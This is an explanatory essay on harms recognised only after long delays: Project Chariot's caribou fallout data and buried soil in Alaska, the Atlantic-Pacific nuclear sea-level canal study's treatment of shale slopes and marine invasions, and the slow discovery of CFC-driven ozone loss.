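Hanford's staff had between 5 and 7. Point Hope, the nearest of the five to the site, had the lowest average because its people ate a lot of food from the sea. The people of Anaktuvuk Pass, far inland, got about 90% of their food from caribou, according to Time's *Atomics*. They carried 25 times as much caesium as the people of Point Hope, though they lived well outside the 100-mile radius in which the AEC had counted villages.

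The measurements showed that exposure depended more on what people ate than on how far they lived from an explosion, although the AEC had treated remoteness as protection when it chose the site. Winter offered no protection either, because caribou turn to lichens then. *Fallout Strontium-90 and Cesium-137 in Northern Alaskan Ecosystems During 1959-1970* describes experiments in which caesium took more than ten years to fall by half in lichens, so a single release could have stayed in the food chain for decades.

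None of this proved that Chariot would have hurt anyone. The average level at Anaktuvuk Pass was less than half the official population limit of 1,000 nanocuries, and all of it came from weapons-test fallout. In August 1962 the AEC maintained that the studies had "not revealed any way" in which the project would endanger local people or the species they depended on. That could be true even if every measurement was correct, provided the blast added little to the existing fallout.

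Viereck thought most Alaskans could safely eat caribou at the levels of 1960 and 1961, but inland caribou eaters might reach the limit. The summer counts may also have understated the problem, since reindeer-eating Sámi in Finland carried about twice as much caesium in early spring. Time reported that a year later the average burden had risen by 50% and one person had 1,230 nanocuries. That left less room for a further release of radioactivity than the AEC's statement implied.

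### The objectors and their allies

Several of the university's scientists objected to AEC officials playing down the risk from fallout. Leslie Viereck, the botanist who later compiled the radioactivity report, resigned from the contract work in protest in 1961, and the university declined to keep him as a teacher. William Pruitt, a zoologist who had sampled the caribou, resisted changes to his report and criticised the project publicly. The university fired him in 1962. After a campaign by its faculty, it gave both men honorary doctorates in 1993.

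The Iñupiat of Point Hope hunted caribou and gathered berries and seabird eggs around Cape Thompson. AEC officials visited them repeatedly but failed to gain their support. The villagers also opposed the transfer of the land, and the AEC never got it. After talks in 1959 with the Department of the Interior and one of Alaska's senators, the AEC left its application for the land pending and worked under a permit that covered only studies.

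The villagers and scientists found allies outside Alaska. In 1961 the biologist Barry Commoner, whose Committee for Nuclear Information explained nuclear risks to the public, published an article on Chariot's biological dangers. The Sierra Club and the Wilderness Society also opposed the project. A 1989 article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, quoted by Atlas Obscura, called Chariot "possibly the first government project challenged on ecological grounds".

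On 24 August 1962 the Atomic Energy Commission announced that it would "defer, for the present," any decision on whether to recommend the experiment to the President. It said that some of the data it had wanted were now available or could come from other tests. In its summary of the announcement, the AEC admitted no error and gave no sign that the opposition had influenced the decision. It put the camp under caretakers and never formally cancelled the project.

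### Why the AEC stopped

Later official accounts give more weight to the opposition. The Department of Energy, which inherited the AEC's sites, attributes the cancellation to strong public opposition, but says the AEC also considered information from other Plowshare work. A 1993 environmental assessment, quoted by Wright (1995), cites public pressure and a lack of state support. Both versions come from interested parties, since the AEC had reason not to credit its critics in 1962, and officials in 1993 were trying to calm the same villages.

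The weak economic case made the project easier to drop, because a harbour without customers could be justified only by the data it would produce, and the AEC could look for data elsewhere. It does not explain the timing, however, since the AEC knew about it by 1959 and carried on for three more years.

Sedan fits the timing better. The AEC fired it seven weeks before the announcement, and Gerald Johnson, who directed Plowshare, described it as "an alternative to Chariot". By O'Neill's account, the idea came from frustration with recommendations to cancel the Alaskan project. If so, Chariot's opponents helped bring about the test that replaced it. But Sedan was a single charge, and Chariot's last design was meant to show what a row of nuclear charges would do. The AEC did not test that until Buggy in 1968, so the data from Sedan can't be the whole explanation.

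The influence of the science is harder to judge. The AEC never publicly accepted the biologists' warnings, and the counts from Anaktuvuk Pass came too late to affect most of the dispute. But the findings on lichens and caribou had circulated since 1960–61 and gave people outside Alaska a specific mechanism to worry about. The studies also showed that the blast would thaw the permafrost and make the harbour's slopes unstable, so the results of the blast would have been a poor guide to digging in warmer places.

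Most plausibly, opposition made Chariot politically damaging when it had no economic purpose to justify it, and Sedan then allowed the AEC to stop without conceding anything.

Any account of what would have happened otherwise is partly guesswork. Without the studies, Point Hope would probably still have objected, and Scandinavian scientists had already traced high strontium levels in reindeer to lichens. But most of the early Alaskan data came from work for Chariot, so the radioactive burdens at Anaktuvuk Pass might have gone unmeasured for years. If Viereck and Pruitt had kept quiet, the public would have heard about the findings mainly from an agency that saw no danger in them. Without resistance from Point Hope, the AEC might have got its land before the biologists had finished. A profitable coal port would have given Alaska's politicians and businesses a reason to keep supporting the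 project whatever the biologists found, and without Sedan the AEC would have had no ready substitute to cite when it backed down.

### The soil that stayed behind

Scientists from the U.S. Geological Survey were still working at the site when the AEC announced the deferral. The committee had wanted to know whether fallout would reach drinking water, and Piper made a rough estimate from assumed figures in *Potential Effects of Project Chariot on Local Water Supplies*. The field test ran from 20 to 25 August 1962, according to the Alaska Department of Environmental Conservation's *Site Report*. The scientists spread radioactive material, including soil with fallout from Sedan, on small plots beside a creek and simulated rain to see how far the material moved. They then piled up the contaminated soil and covered it with 1.2 metres of clean earth.

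They put up no fence or warning sign. O'Neill learned of the mound in August 1992 from documents he had requested under the Freedom of Information Act. *Secret Burial of A-Waste in Alaska in '62 Disclosed* (Los Angeles Times, 1992) reported that, according to the documents, an AEC official had criticised the Survey for apparently exceeding the burial limits for two of the isotopes by a factor of 1,000. The official had therefore recognised at least part of the error at the time, but the villagers did not hear of it for thirty years.

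The health risk seems to have been small. Two of the main tracers had decayed away, and risk assessments found no danger from either the 1962 or the 1992 levels, so officials first decided to leave the mound in place. Residents, who had seen cancer rates rise for decades, did not trust the officials. "They can hide it for 30 years," Point Hope's mayor, Ray Koonuk, told Reuters. Federal studies in the 1980s had found that the cancers were mostly lung and cervical, and one suggested that smoking and a lack of early screening had more to do with the increase.

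In 1993 the Department of Energy dug up about 124 cubic metres of soil and shipped it to Nevada, mainly to reassure the villages. Wright, who supervised the replanting, found that the clean-up vehicles had churned the access trail into mud more than 60 centimetres deep in places. Concerns raised by the clean-up also led to a wider search for liabilities at other Plowshare sites, which the Desert Research Institute (2011) carried out between 2002 and 2008.

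In 1960, drillers at Cape Thompson switched to refrigerated diesel because their usual fluid thawed the permafrost and made the test holes collapse. A Point Hope resident raised the matter with the state in 2009, and the state reopened the site in 2011. "The Department of Energy thought this site was closed," one of its officials told the Anchorage Daily News (2014). The department removed 786 tons of contaminated soil in summer 2014, at a cost of about $3 million. Some diesel remains below the top of the permafrost, where the state considers it impracticable to remove.

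## Which errors did the sea-level canal study catch, and which did it leave open?

The Alaskan harbour was partly a rehearsal for digging a much larger sea-level canal between the Atlantic and the Pacific. The Panama Canal, which opened in 1914, uses locks to lift ships 26 metres to Gatun Lake, a freshwater reservoir, and lower them again on the other side. By the 1960s the largest ships no longer fitted the locks. A sea-level canal would need no locks and far fewer workers. Digging one by ordinary means looked too expensive, but nuclear explosives seemed likely to make it affordable.

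In January 1964 Panamanians rioted against American control of the Canal Zone, the land on either side of the canal. President Johnson responded by offering a new treaty and announcing a search for a new canal route. Congress created the Atlantic-Pacific Interoceanic Canal Study Commission, gave it $17.5 million and told it to report by June 1968, later extended to December 1970. None of its five members was a biologist. The chairman, Robert Anderson, was also negotiating the treaty with Panama. The others were Raymond Hill, a water engineer; Kenneth Fields, a retired general who had served in the Atomic Energy Commission; Robert Storey, a lawyer; and Milton Eisenhower, a university president. Keiner's *Deep Cut* (2020), a history of the canal plan, draws on declassified transcripts of the commission's meetings.

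The favoured path, Route 17, crossed the thinly populated forest of the Darién in eastern Panama. *The Nuclear Sea-Level Canal Engineering Feasibility Field Studies and Epistemic Risk* (Keiner, 2025) describes the original design, in which engineers would have fired 294 nuclear charges in 14 detonations to cut a channel about 300 metres wide through 74 kilometres of land that rose to 335 metres. The total yield of 166.4 megatons would have been 1,600 times that of Sedan, the largest American excavation test. About 30,000 people would have had to leave. The main alternative, Route 25 in north-western Colombia, would have used 150 charges totalling 120 megatons.

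### Clay shale on Route 17

When planners chose the routes in 1964, they assumed that Route 17 ran mostly through basalt, a hard volcanic rock. Some of their geological data dated from the late nineteenth century. Drilling crews in the Chucunaque valley, in the middle of the route, later found clay shale along about 32 kilometres, nearly half the route's length. The commission discussed the result in March 1968.

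The ground beside any cut pushes towards the hole under its own weight, and only its strength holds it back. Explosions leave steep sides. Danny Boy, a small test in Nevada in 1962, made a crater with slopes of up to 45 degrees near the top. Such slopes can stand in a dry desert, but wet clay shale is much weaker. General Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers, the commission's engineering agent, gave figures for the shale in *Status of the Interoceanic Canal Study*, while the final report was still in preparation. The shale might need banks as flat as 1 in 14 (about 4 degrees). He thought nuclear explosives could produce slopes of 1 in 8 (about 7 degrees) at best, and nobody had demonstrated even that.

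The difference matters because flat banks take up so much land. In a cut 60 metres deep, each bank would reach back 60 metres at 45 degrees, 480 metres at 1 in 8, and 840 metres at 1 in 14. The engineers looked for ways to flatten the slopes with several rows of charges, with oversized craters or by washing the ground down with water, but none gave a stable bank. They concluded that crews would have to dig the valley by ordinary means, which removed most of the reason for using explosives on the rest of the route. In 1964 planners had thought Route 17 the only canal they could build for less than a billion dollars. Groves's estimates, in millions of dollars, were very different:

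| Route | Conventional digging | Nuclear digging and related costs | Other construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17, Panama (partly nuclear) | 1,800 | 500 | 600 | 2,900 |
| 25, Colombia (partly nuclear) | 800 | 400 | 700 | 1,900 |
| 10, Panama (conventional) | 2,200 | – | 500 | 2,700 |
| 14, Panama (conventional) | 2,300 | – | 500 | 2,800 |

The shale did not greatly surprise engineers, since the same kind of rock had caused the worst landslides during the building of the first canal. The physicists at Livermore were slower to accept the problem. They ran experiments with chemical explosives to model nuclear charges in wet shale, and Hill came back from a visit complaining of "wishful thinking". In March 1970 John Kelly, who ran the AEC's division for peaceful nuclear explosives, reported that Soviet physicists saw no difficulty. They said an explosion squeezes the water out of clay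 and hardens it, so the slopes stand better than dug ones. Hill replied that no nuclear crater was old enough to show how its slopes would last. A year later the wet walls of the Soviet Taiga trough slumped. The walls were loose sediment, not shale, so the test did not settle the argument, but it supported Hill more than Kelly.

Fields described the dispute as one between scientists and engineers, and said the commissioners could not decide who was right. They did not need to, because they were unwilling to recommend the method without convincing evidence that the slopes would stand.

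The commission kept the finding about the shale from the public for more than a year because it weakened the American position in the treaty talks. Draft treaties of 1967 gave Panama a veto over nuclear digging, but Panama could hardly use it without losing the canal as long as the old canal was becoming obsolete and explosives seemed the only affordable way to replace it. *Deep Cut* quotes John Sheffey, the commission's executive director, who wanted the 1968 annual report to reveal enough to avoid surprising Congress later, but nothing that would handicap the negotiators. President Johnson left the shale out of his public message on that report. The next year's report acknowledged it, but President Nixon also left it out of his message. In October 1969 Fields still wanted to fire Sturtevant, a planned 170-kiloton excavation test, partly because giving up nuclear digging would put the United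 States at Panama's mercy. Nixon's administration let the season for the test pass without firing it.

The secrecy did no physical damage, because construction was not about to start. It could have been dangerous closer to construction, because the people who were going to live beside the canal would not have known that its banks might slide.

By July 1970 the commissioners were openly surprised by how their view of nuclear excavation had changed. Anderson recalled that they had started "with the idea that we were going to dig a nuclear canal", and Eisenhower and Storey said they had shared the enthusiasm. Hill said that most of the fieldwork had aimed to show that nuclear excavation was feasible, but "we proved the opposite of what we expected."

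That was a little too strong. They had good reason to think that explosives would fail in one valley, but the question was still open on Route 25, where the high ground was volcanic rock under other sediments. Groves noted that nobody had tested charges in the megaton range, blasts in very wet rock, or long rows of large charges in uneven country. He could not recommend the method, but he wanted the tests to continue. The commissioners also predicted in their final report that nuclear explosions would "someday" move earth on a massive scale.

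### Two oceans that had been apart for three million years

The second possible error was opening a route for marine animals between the tropical Atlantic and the Pacific. The Isthmus of Panama had separated the two oceans for about three million years, and Gatun Lake still kept nearly all marine animals from crossing because few of them survive in fresh water. A sea-level canal would remove that barrier whether or not crews dug it with explosives.

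In July 1965 John Irwin, Anderson's deputy in the treaty talks, asked the commission whether it would study the canal's effects on marine life. A zoologist had asked him about this, probably after reading a new article by Ira Rubinoff, a marine biologist at the Smithsonian Institution's research station in Panama. The commission's engineering agent at the time replied that such work was "far beyond the scope" of its concerns. Irwin warned that the commission would eventually have to answer biologists, even if their findings did not affect whether a canal could be dug.

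Rubinoff set out his case more fully in *Science* in 1968. The rising isthmus had split many marine species into two populations, which then evolved separately. If they met again, some pairs might interbreed. Others would compete for food and space, and one might drive the other out. His laboratory crossed gobies, a family of small fish, from the two coasts, and the offspring varied in how well they survived, so the outcome followed no simple rule. He also cited the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through canals into the Great Lakes and ruined fisheries there. He expected extinctions, including of species that nobody had yet described. He wanted a ten-year survey of both coasts before the canal opened and an independent commission to control experiments on this scale, but he did not ask the government to drop the canal.

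John Briggs, an expert on fish and their distribution, thought that preparing for the experiment was irrelevant if the experiment would destroy species for ever. In January 1969 he calculated that 6,720 Atlantic species would move west through the canal and 4,480 Pacific species would move east. In *The Sea-Level Panama Canal Controversy* (1973), Briggs based his forecast on two principles. The first was that when a barrier between two regions opens, species spread mainly from the region with more species, which he considered to be the Caribbean side. The second was that habitats along mainland coasts already hold about as many species as they can, so a new species can establish itself only by eliminating a resident one. He therefore expected the loss of perhaps thousands of Pacific species.

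Rubinoff and others criticised his statistics. The two figures are in an exact ratio of three to two, so they look more like calculations from assumed totals and percentages than actual counts.

Robert Topp, a young researcher at the Smithsonian's station, rejected Briggs's main precedent, the spread of Red Sea animals through the Suez Canal into the eastern Mediterranean. Topp thought those animals had filled empty niches in a sea with relatively few species. He considered the waters on both sides of Panama already full, so he expected most newcomers to fail and perhaps a few to enrich the Caribbean. Briggs also thought the habitats were full but drew the opposite conclusion. They disagreed about whether an arriving species would usually be the stronger competitor, which almost nobody had measured.

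Sheffey's more practical objection was that ships had carried animals through the existing canal on their hulls and in their ballast water for half a century without obvious harm. Two visiting biologists supplied some evidence. Robert Menzies towed marine animals wrapped in cheesecloth through the canal and found that some survived. Richard Chesher learned that since 1956 many ships had had to take on ballast before entering, which they emptied on the far side. Rubinoff replied that ships seldom carried enough individuals of one species to found a population. He added that Menzies had chosen shore animals already used to fresh water, and that Chesher had ignored the toxic coatings inside ballast tanks.

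Gilbert Voss of the University of Miami, whose team had spent years trawling both coasts, saw no valid biological reason to oppose a canal dug without nuclear explosives, especially one with safeguards. He made an exception for two Pacific animals, a venomous sea snake and a relative of the crown-of-thorns, the starfish then destroying coral on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. Rubinoff had offered the snakes to predatory fish from both oceans, and the Atlantic fish were much more likely to attack them and die.

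In December 1969 Briggs organised a symposium in Boston on the canal. The speakers agreed almost unanimously that mixing the species would have only slight effects, which surprised Gerald Bakus, a coral specialist who was compiling a report for the National Academy of Sciences. Rubinoff blamed the agreement on ignorance of basic ecology. The agreement was evidence of expert opinion at the time, but it rested on the same thin data as the warnings, and biologists paid little attention to marine invasions until decades later.

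### What the Academy's committee asked for

In 1968 Ernst Mayr, an evolutionary biologist at Harvard, began pressing the National Academy of Sciences, which advises the American government, to take up the canal. In 1969 the Academy formed a ten-member committee led by Mayr and paid for by the commission. The committee's 231-page report of 1970 asked for at least ten years of baseline study before construction, including a bank of tissue samples for later genetic work. It also asked for a barrier, possibly hot water, fresh water or a physical obstacle, to keep animals from crossing. Mayr compared the barrier to quarantine for astronauts back from the moon, because in both cases the danger was probably small but worth avoiding at almost any cost.

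The survey would have cost $4 million to set up and about $2 million a year to run, or about $24 million over ten years. That is less than 1% of the commission's final estimate of $2.88 billion for a conventional canal. The survey need not have delayed the project, because the commission did not expect construction to start until about 1982.

By 1972, biologists who disagreed about the danger of marine species crossing between the oceans still wanted some protection against it. Briggs reports that at a congress in Monaco that year Voss, who dismissed the "dire warnings", proposed a nuclear power station to heat the canal water enough to kill anything swimming through. Rubinoff, who called his more pessimistic colleagues "harbingers of doom", still wanted research on ways to prevent crossings. A third speaker pointed out that shrimp from the Bay of Panama were the country's third-largest export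 and insisted on a tested barrier. Briggs preferred keeping the freshwater lake and adding a third, larger set of locks to the existing canal, for about $850 million.

### Missing data, read two ways

The Atlantic-Pacific Interoceanic Canal Study Commission judged the ecological risk of a conventional sea-level canal "acceptable" in *Interoceanic Canal Studies-1970* (1970). The report's chapter on the environment was four pages long and mentioned the Academy's committee in one sentence. Most of the detail was in an appendix to the engineering annex. The commissioners allowed for adding a barrier later if research showed a need for one. Mayr protested to *Science* that his committee had warned of a great danger it could not prove, and that the commission had turned this into "since we can't prove it, the danger is minimal."

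The same people had refused to recommend nuclear digging because nobody could prove it would work. *Deep Cut* points out this contrast, and the transcripts suggest several reasons for it.

The commissioners put the burden of proof on different sides in the two cases. They were supposed to recommend a way of building a canal, so they would not endorse a method until it had been shown to work. But they already favoured a canal when the biologists objected, and they expected the biologists to prove the harm. The commissioners also had more to lose from landslides, which would have blocked the channel and embarrassed everyone who had approved it, than from the loss of a Pacific crab species, which might have gone unnoticed for years.

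They also had definite evidence for judging the slopes. Drill cores showed what the ground was made of, and engineers could compare the slope it needed with the slope they could make and estimate the cost of the difference. Nobody could produce a similar estimate for the oceans. Briggs's totals came closest, but his own colleagues did not trust them.

Contempt for the critics also played a part. Hill spoke of "wild eyed nature groups", and the commissioners lumped scientists who wanted research money together with activists who wanted to stop the project. In early 1969 they had approved a $214,000 computer study of species movements because they wanted an answer for conservationists, although Anderson doubted that the results would affect the decision. The contractor, the Battelle Memorial Institute, concluded that open-water animals such as the sea snake would very rarely get through the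 canal. It paid much less attention to species that live on or near the bottom.

In the commission's defence, it had paid for Mayr's committee, its experts disagreed, and a decision to build was still years away. It also asked for further study if the government went ahead. Keiner argues that historians have relied too much on Mayr's version, and that seems fair. Even so, the commissioners were stricter about landslides than about the spread of marine species, which would be harder to reverse. Dredgers had repeatedly cleared landslides from the first canal, but there is no practical way to remove a starfish once it is breeding throughout the Caribbean.

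### What Suez and Panama have shown since

The Suez Canal supports Briggs on the direction of species movement. He counted 140 Red Sea species established in the eastern Mediterranean by 1972, and very few that had gone the other way. Hundreds have now entered, according to *Invasion genomics of lionfish in the Mediterranean Sea* (2024). *Historical baselines in marine bioinvasions* (2018) reports that the canal's cross-section has grown from 300 square metres to 5,200, so a forecast made for the canal of 1869 would have been out of date long ago.

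Invasions can also start long after a canal opens. The lionfish, a venomous predator from the Red Sea, was seen once off Israel in 1991, 122 years after the Suez Canal opened. *Microbiota dynamics in lionfish (Pterois)* (2025) dates its establishment to around 2012, and by 2024 it had reached Sicily. Sheffey's argument that Panama had seen no obvious harm in half a century is therefore weak reassurance.

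The evidence on damage favors Topp more. Biologists have recorded nothing at Suez like the loss of thousands of species that Briggs predicted for the Pacific. *Native habitat affinities predict fish invasions with post‐invasion habitat shifts* (2026) reports that fish from the Red Sea did not generally become more abundant in the Mediterranean, and that they came to use habitats there in a way indistinguishable from native fish. Briggs's best example has also become less clear-cut. He cited research showing that a Red Sea lizardfish had spread at the expense of the native hake, but *Growth, mortality, and exploitation of Saurida lessepsianus* (2025) reports that the lizardfish now supports a valuable fishery.

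It is hard to tell how much harm the newcomers have done, because the sea has also warmed. The easternmost Mediterranean is about 3°C warmer than it was three decades ago, and *New records of non-indigenous species from the eastern Mediterranean Sea* (2024) attributes massive collapses of native species to the heat. Those collapses make room for tropical arrivals. Topp's own objection to comparing Suez with Panama also still applies. If Red Sea animals found empty places in the Mediterranean, their failure to wipe out the residents is little evidence of what would happen off Panama, where fewer places are empty.

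Panama has since provided a test of the freshwater barrier. In 2016 the canal authorities opened a third set of larger locks, broadly the kind of expansion that Briggs had recommended as the safe alternative. Each passage through them lets more seawater into Gatun Lake. Researchers compared standardised catches from 2013–2016 with catches from 2019–2023, and Neumann, in *Not only ships, but also many fish use the Panama Canal*, a press release from one of their institutes, gives the results:

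| Share of the lake's fish by weight | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Marine fish | 26% | 76% |
| Introduced freshwater fish | 57% | 13% |
| Native freshwater fish | 17% | 11% |

Of the marine species, 18 came from the Atlantic and five from the Pacific. Large predators such as the tarpon make up most of the weight, and the change has affected local fishermen. In 2026 *First Confirmed Record of a Bull Shark in Lake Gatun* added a shark to the list. The only earlier credible record of any shark in the canal's locks or fresh water dated from 1937.

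These counts show many more marine fish part of the way across, in a lake that *Environmental DNA (eDNA) reveals potential for interoceanic fish invasions* (2023) describes as a possible stepping stone. They do not show that the two oceans' fish have begun to displace each other. The larger number of Atlantic species fits Briggs's first principle, but the lake is also closer to the Atlantic.

The results weaken Sheffey's argument from the old canal's good record. The lake had been keeping most marine fish out, and they came in within a few years once its barrier weakened. Briggs's alternative was also less safe than he thought. According to EHN's *Expanded Panama Canal reshapes ecosystems, bringing ocean species inland*, managers are now considering new barriers and ways to remove salt, but these would be costly and might not work. Scientists could measure the change only because they had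 surveyed the lake before the new locks opened. Mayr's committee had wanted the same kind of survey for the two coasts.

While the commission was sitting, one introduced predator did great harm to the native fish of Gatun Lake. Peacock bass, freshwater fish brought to Panama for anglers in 1965, escaped and reached the lake in 1967. They soon eliminated six of its eight common native fish species. *100‐year time series reveal little morphological change following impoundment and predator invasion* (2019) reports that the fish community had not recovered 45 years later. The case shows that Topp's hopes for enrichment needed testing before anyone relied on them, but it does not confirm Briggs's forecast, because a lake is smaller and easier to overrun than an ocean.

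### Did politics or geology end the plan?

Historians disagree about why the nuclear canal failed. In Scientific American's *Bypass the Strait of Hormuz with nuclear explosives?* (2026), Keiner cites the budget deficits of the Vietnam War and the difficulty of testing under the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbade explosions that sent radioactive debris across borders. She says that concern about invasive species did not end the project, and mentions the shale as an irony of the studies. In the Environment & Society Portal (2019), Jordan Coulombe argues that earlier work by Keiner and the geographer Scott Kirsch gave too much weight to public relations, and that unstable slopes mattered just as much. The commission's report partly supports him, because the commission wrote that diplomacy, education and payments could probably win public acceptance but saw little prospect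 of flatter slopes.

The two explanations fit different routes. Geology ruled out Route 17, because the shale would have been unstable whatever the politics or funding. It did not rule out Route 25, which on Groves's figures was still $800 million cheaper than any conventional canal. The obstacle there was the lack of tests, which politics and money had delayed and would have delayed even without the shale. Even if the tests had gone ahead on time, planners would probably have had to give up Panama for Colombia, which would have defeated much of the diplomatic purpose.

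Neither explanation applies to the conventional canal, which the commission did recommend. By 1971 a memorandum for the National Security Council, with Irwin as lead author, held that defence and foreign policy no longer justified building it. Irwin also asked for more attention to the ecological effects. Shipping companies showed little interest at a congressional hearing in 1973. When the United States agreed in 1977 to hand over the old canal, the treaty still included an option for a non-nuclear sea-level canal, and the argument about sea snakes and starfish resumed.

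## Why are some harms found only after decades?

People may take decades to recognise a harm, partly because they lack a baseline, a problem that worried the biologists who studied the sea-level canal. A disease can also appear long after the exposure that caused it. A pollutant may build up slowly, or do its damage far from the people who release it. Scientists may mistake a surprising reading for an instrument fault, and companies may hide or dispute evidence against their own products. Most of these causes delayed the discovery that chlorofluorocarbons were thinning the ozone layer. By contrast, inspectors suspected early that asbestos was harmful, but governments still took about a century to ban it.

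### A gas that seemed harmless

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) began as a safety improvement. Refrigerators of the 1920s used gases such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, which could poison a household when they leaked. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, the chemist who had also developed leaded petrol, and his colleagues found that CFCs could replace these gases and were neither flammable nor poisonous. Companies began making CFCs around 1930 and later put them into spray cans, foams and air conditioners. By 1974 they were making about 800,000 tonnes of the two main kinds each year.

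CFCs were safe in a kitchen because they are stable, but that stability also let them accumulate. According to NASA's *Ozone Hole Reaches Its 2026 Maximum* (2026), they circulate in the lower atmosphere for decades without breaking down. Most of what people released was therefore still in the air. It made nobody ill, so doctors and factory inspectors had no cases to report. The British scientist James Lovelock detected one of the gases over the Atlantic in the early 1970s and wrote in 1973 that they posed "no conceivable hazard", which was true at sea level.

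Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, Irvine, and Mario Molina, a young researcher working with him, asked where the gases would end up. In 1974 they published an answer in four steps.

1. A CFC molecule does not dissolve in rain or react with other chemicals near the ground, so it drifts until winds carry it into the stratosphere, the layer of the atmosphere that holds most of the ozone.
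2. High in the stratosphere, where little ozone lies overhead, ultraviolet light is strong enough to break the molecule and free a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a free oxygen atom and gives up its own: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

The chlorine atom is unchanged after the last step and reacts with another ozone molecule. It can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere.

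In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Rowland (1995) recalls sending an early copy of the paper to Paul Crutzen, an atmospheric chemist in Stockholm. According to ESA's *Paul J. Crutzen*, Crutzen immediately modelled how much ozone would disappear if people kept using CFCs. The warning came 44 years after CFC manufacture began and rested on chemistry alone, because nobody had yet observed any ozone loss.

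Even an immediate ban would have worked slowly, because the two main CFCs stay in the atmosphere for an average of roughly 50 and 100 years. Fifty years after all emissions stopped, more than a third of the first and about 60% of the second would remain.

### Damage at the far end of the world

Scientists then expected the damage in the wrong place. According to *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018), by Bhartia and McPeters of NASA, the consensus was that ozone loss would show first at a height of about 40 kilometres, where there is little ozone to lose. Scientists expected the total amount overhead to fall by only about 1% a decade, so natural variation would hide the change for ten years or more.

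The large losses came much lower down, over Antarctica, in spring. Each winter a ring of strong winds called the polar vortex traps air there that is cold enough for thin clouds to form. Chlorine compounds that do not attack ozone react on the cloud particles and turn into forms that sunlight easily splits. When the sun returns, the freed chlorine destroys ozone within weeks. The cycle proposed in 1974 needs free oxygen atoms, which are scarce at that height, but in the cold two chlorine monoxide molecules can pair up and release their chlorine without them. The 1974 theory was right that chlorine destroys ozone, but it did not include this pairing reaction, which makes the most effective cycle possible.

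Most of the chlorine that destroyed ozone over Antarctica came from the Northern Hemisphere, and the abstract of Molina's *Polar Ozone Depletion (Nobel Lecture)* emphasises this separation of cause and effect. People who used spray cans in Chicago had no reason to connect them with the sky over Antarctica. The continent has no permanent residents, so only people working at one of a few research stations or on a satellite project could have noticed the loss.

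In hindsight, the Antarctic ozone hole begins to appear in the data around 1976, according to the University at Albany's *Measured Ozone Depletion*, about nine years before anyone announced it. The lowest value NASA lists over Antarctica fell from 194 Dobson units in 1979 to 173 in 1982, 154 in 1983, 124 in 1985 and 73 in 1994. At ground-level pressure, 100 Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick.

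A low ozone reading was hard to interpret without earlier measurements to compare it with. From 1970 onwards, a satellite occasionally measured very low values over Antarctica, but Bhartia and McPeters say that nobody knew whether they were real. The British Antarctic Survey had a record for comparison because its staff had measured ozone from the ground at Halley Bay since the 1950s. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin used these measurements to show that October ozone there had fallen from about 300 Dobson units to about 200.

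Europe has an even longer baseline. *Camada de ozônio está se recuperando, mas seu buraco atingiu o pico* (2026) reports that observers at Arosa and Davos in Switzerland have measured ozone for a century, so their record shows ozone levels before CFCs. Such records need continuous funding, even in years when nothing happens. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a United Nations agency, has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

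### What the satellite software did with the low values

Many accounts attribute the delay to a computer. The Lawrence Hall of Science's *OZ6. The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, a teaching text, says that NASA had programmed its computer to ignore readings outside the expected range. In this version, NASA's scientists found the low values only when they went back through their records after the British announcement.

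Bhartia and McPeters, who worked on the data, dispute this. The satellite, Nimbus-7, measured ultraviolet sunlight scattered back from the atmosphere. The software calculated the amount of ozone by comparing this measurement with 21 standard profiles of how ozone varies with height, which covered totals from 200 to 650 units. It flagged readings far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. When the team processed the data for September and October 1983, the software flagged a great many readings over Antarctica. Bhartia and McPeters say the team noticed within hours.

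NASA's scientists could not tell at first whether the ozone hole was real. The satellite was years past its planned one-year life, so they suspected its instrument, but they ruled that out. They then checked readings from the South Pole ground station, which they trusted. Those readings were normal, about twice as high as the satellite's, but they were wrong, presumably because of an operator's mistake. The correct readings from Halley Bay would have helped, but the British had not sent them to the data centre that supplied NASA. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether a satellite could confirm his low values, but his letter went to a centre that did not run the satellite.

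Better data from the South Pole arrived in October 1984 and matched the satellite measurements. The team submitted a summary to a conference that December and presented the first map of the hole there in August 1985, three months after the British paper was published.

This is the team's own defence of its work. But *Seven years of total ozone from the TOMS instrument*, another NASA report, on data quality, records the same disagreement with the South Pole station. The submission in December 1984 also contradicts the claim that nobody at NASA saw the low values until the British had published. If the dates are right, the flags caused very little delay. Slow processing took eight months, the faulty ground readings another four, and the wait for the conference ten more. The textbook story is still a fair warning about automatic limits, since these low values would have stayed hidden if nobody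 had checked what the software was rejecting.

### Did the ozone treaty come in time?

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987. It first required industrial countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. Later amendments ended almost all production in those countries by 1996 and in the rest of the world by 2010. When diplomats signed the protocol, scientists were still flying aircraft into the Antarctic ozone hole to confirm that chlorine was the cause. Bhartia and McPeters doubt that the discovery of the hole directly produced the treaty, because plans to phase out the chemicals were already under way. They think the discovery mattered far more in persuading the public and politicians to accept the cuts.

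The recognition lag was 55 years, from first use in 1930 to general recognition in 1985. The withdrawal lag was another 25 years, to 2010, for a total of 80. Someone who thinks the 1974 paper should have been enough would count a recognition lag of 44 years and a withdrawal lag of 36. The correction window differed between the two harms.

- **The yearly hole over Antarctica.** If the hole began to form around 1976, the window was shorter than 46 years. Even a ban on the day the 1974 paper appeared might have come too late, because CFCs already released take years to reach the polar stratosphere.
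- **The loss of most ozone worldwide.** In 2009 a team led by Paul Newman of NASA simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3% a year. Two-thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The window for preventing that was longer than 80 years, so governments stopped in time.

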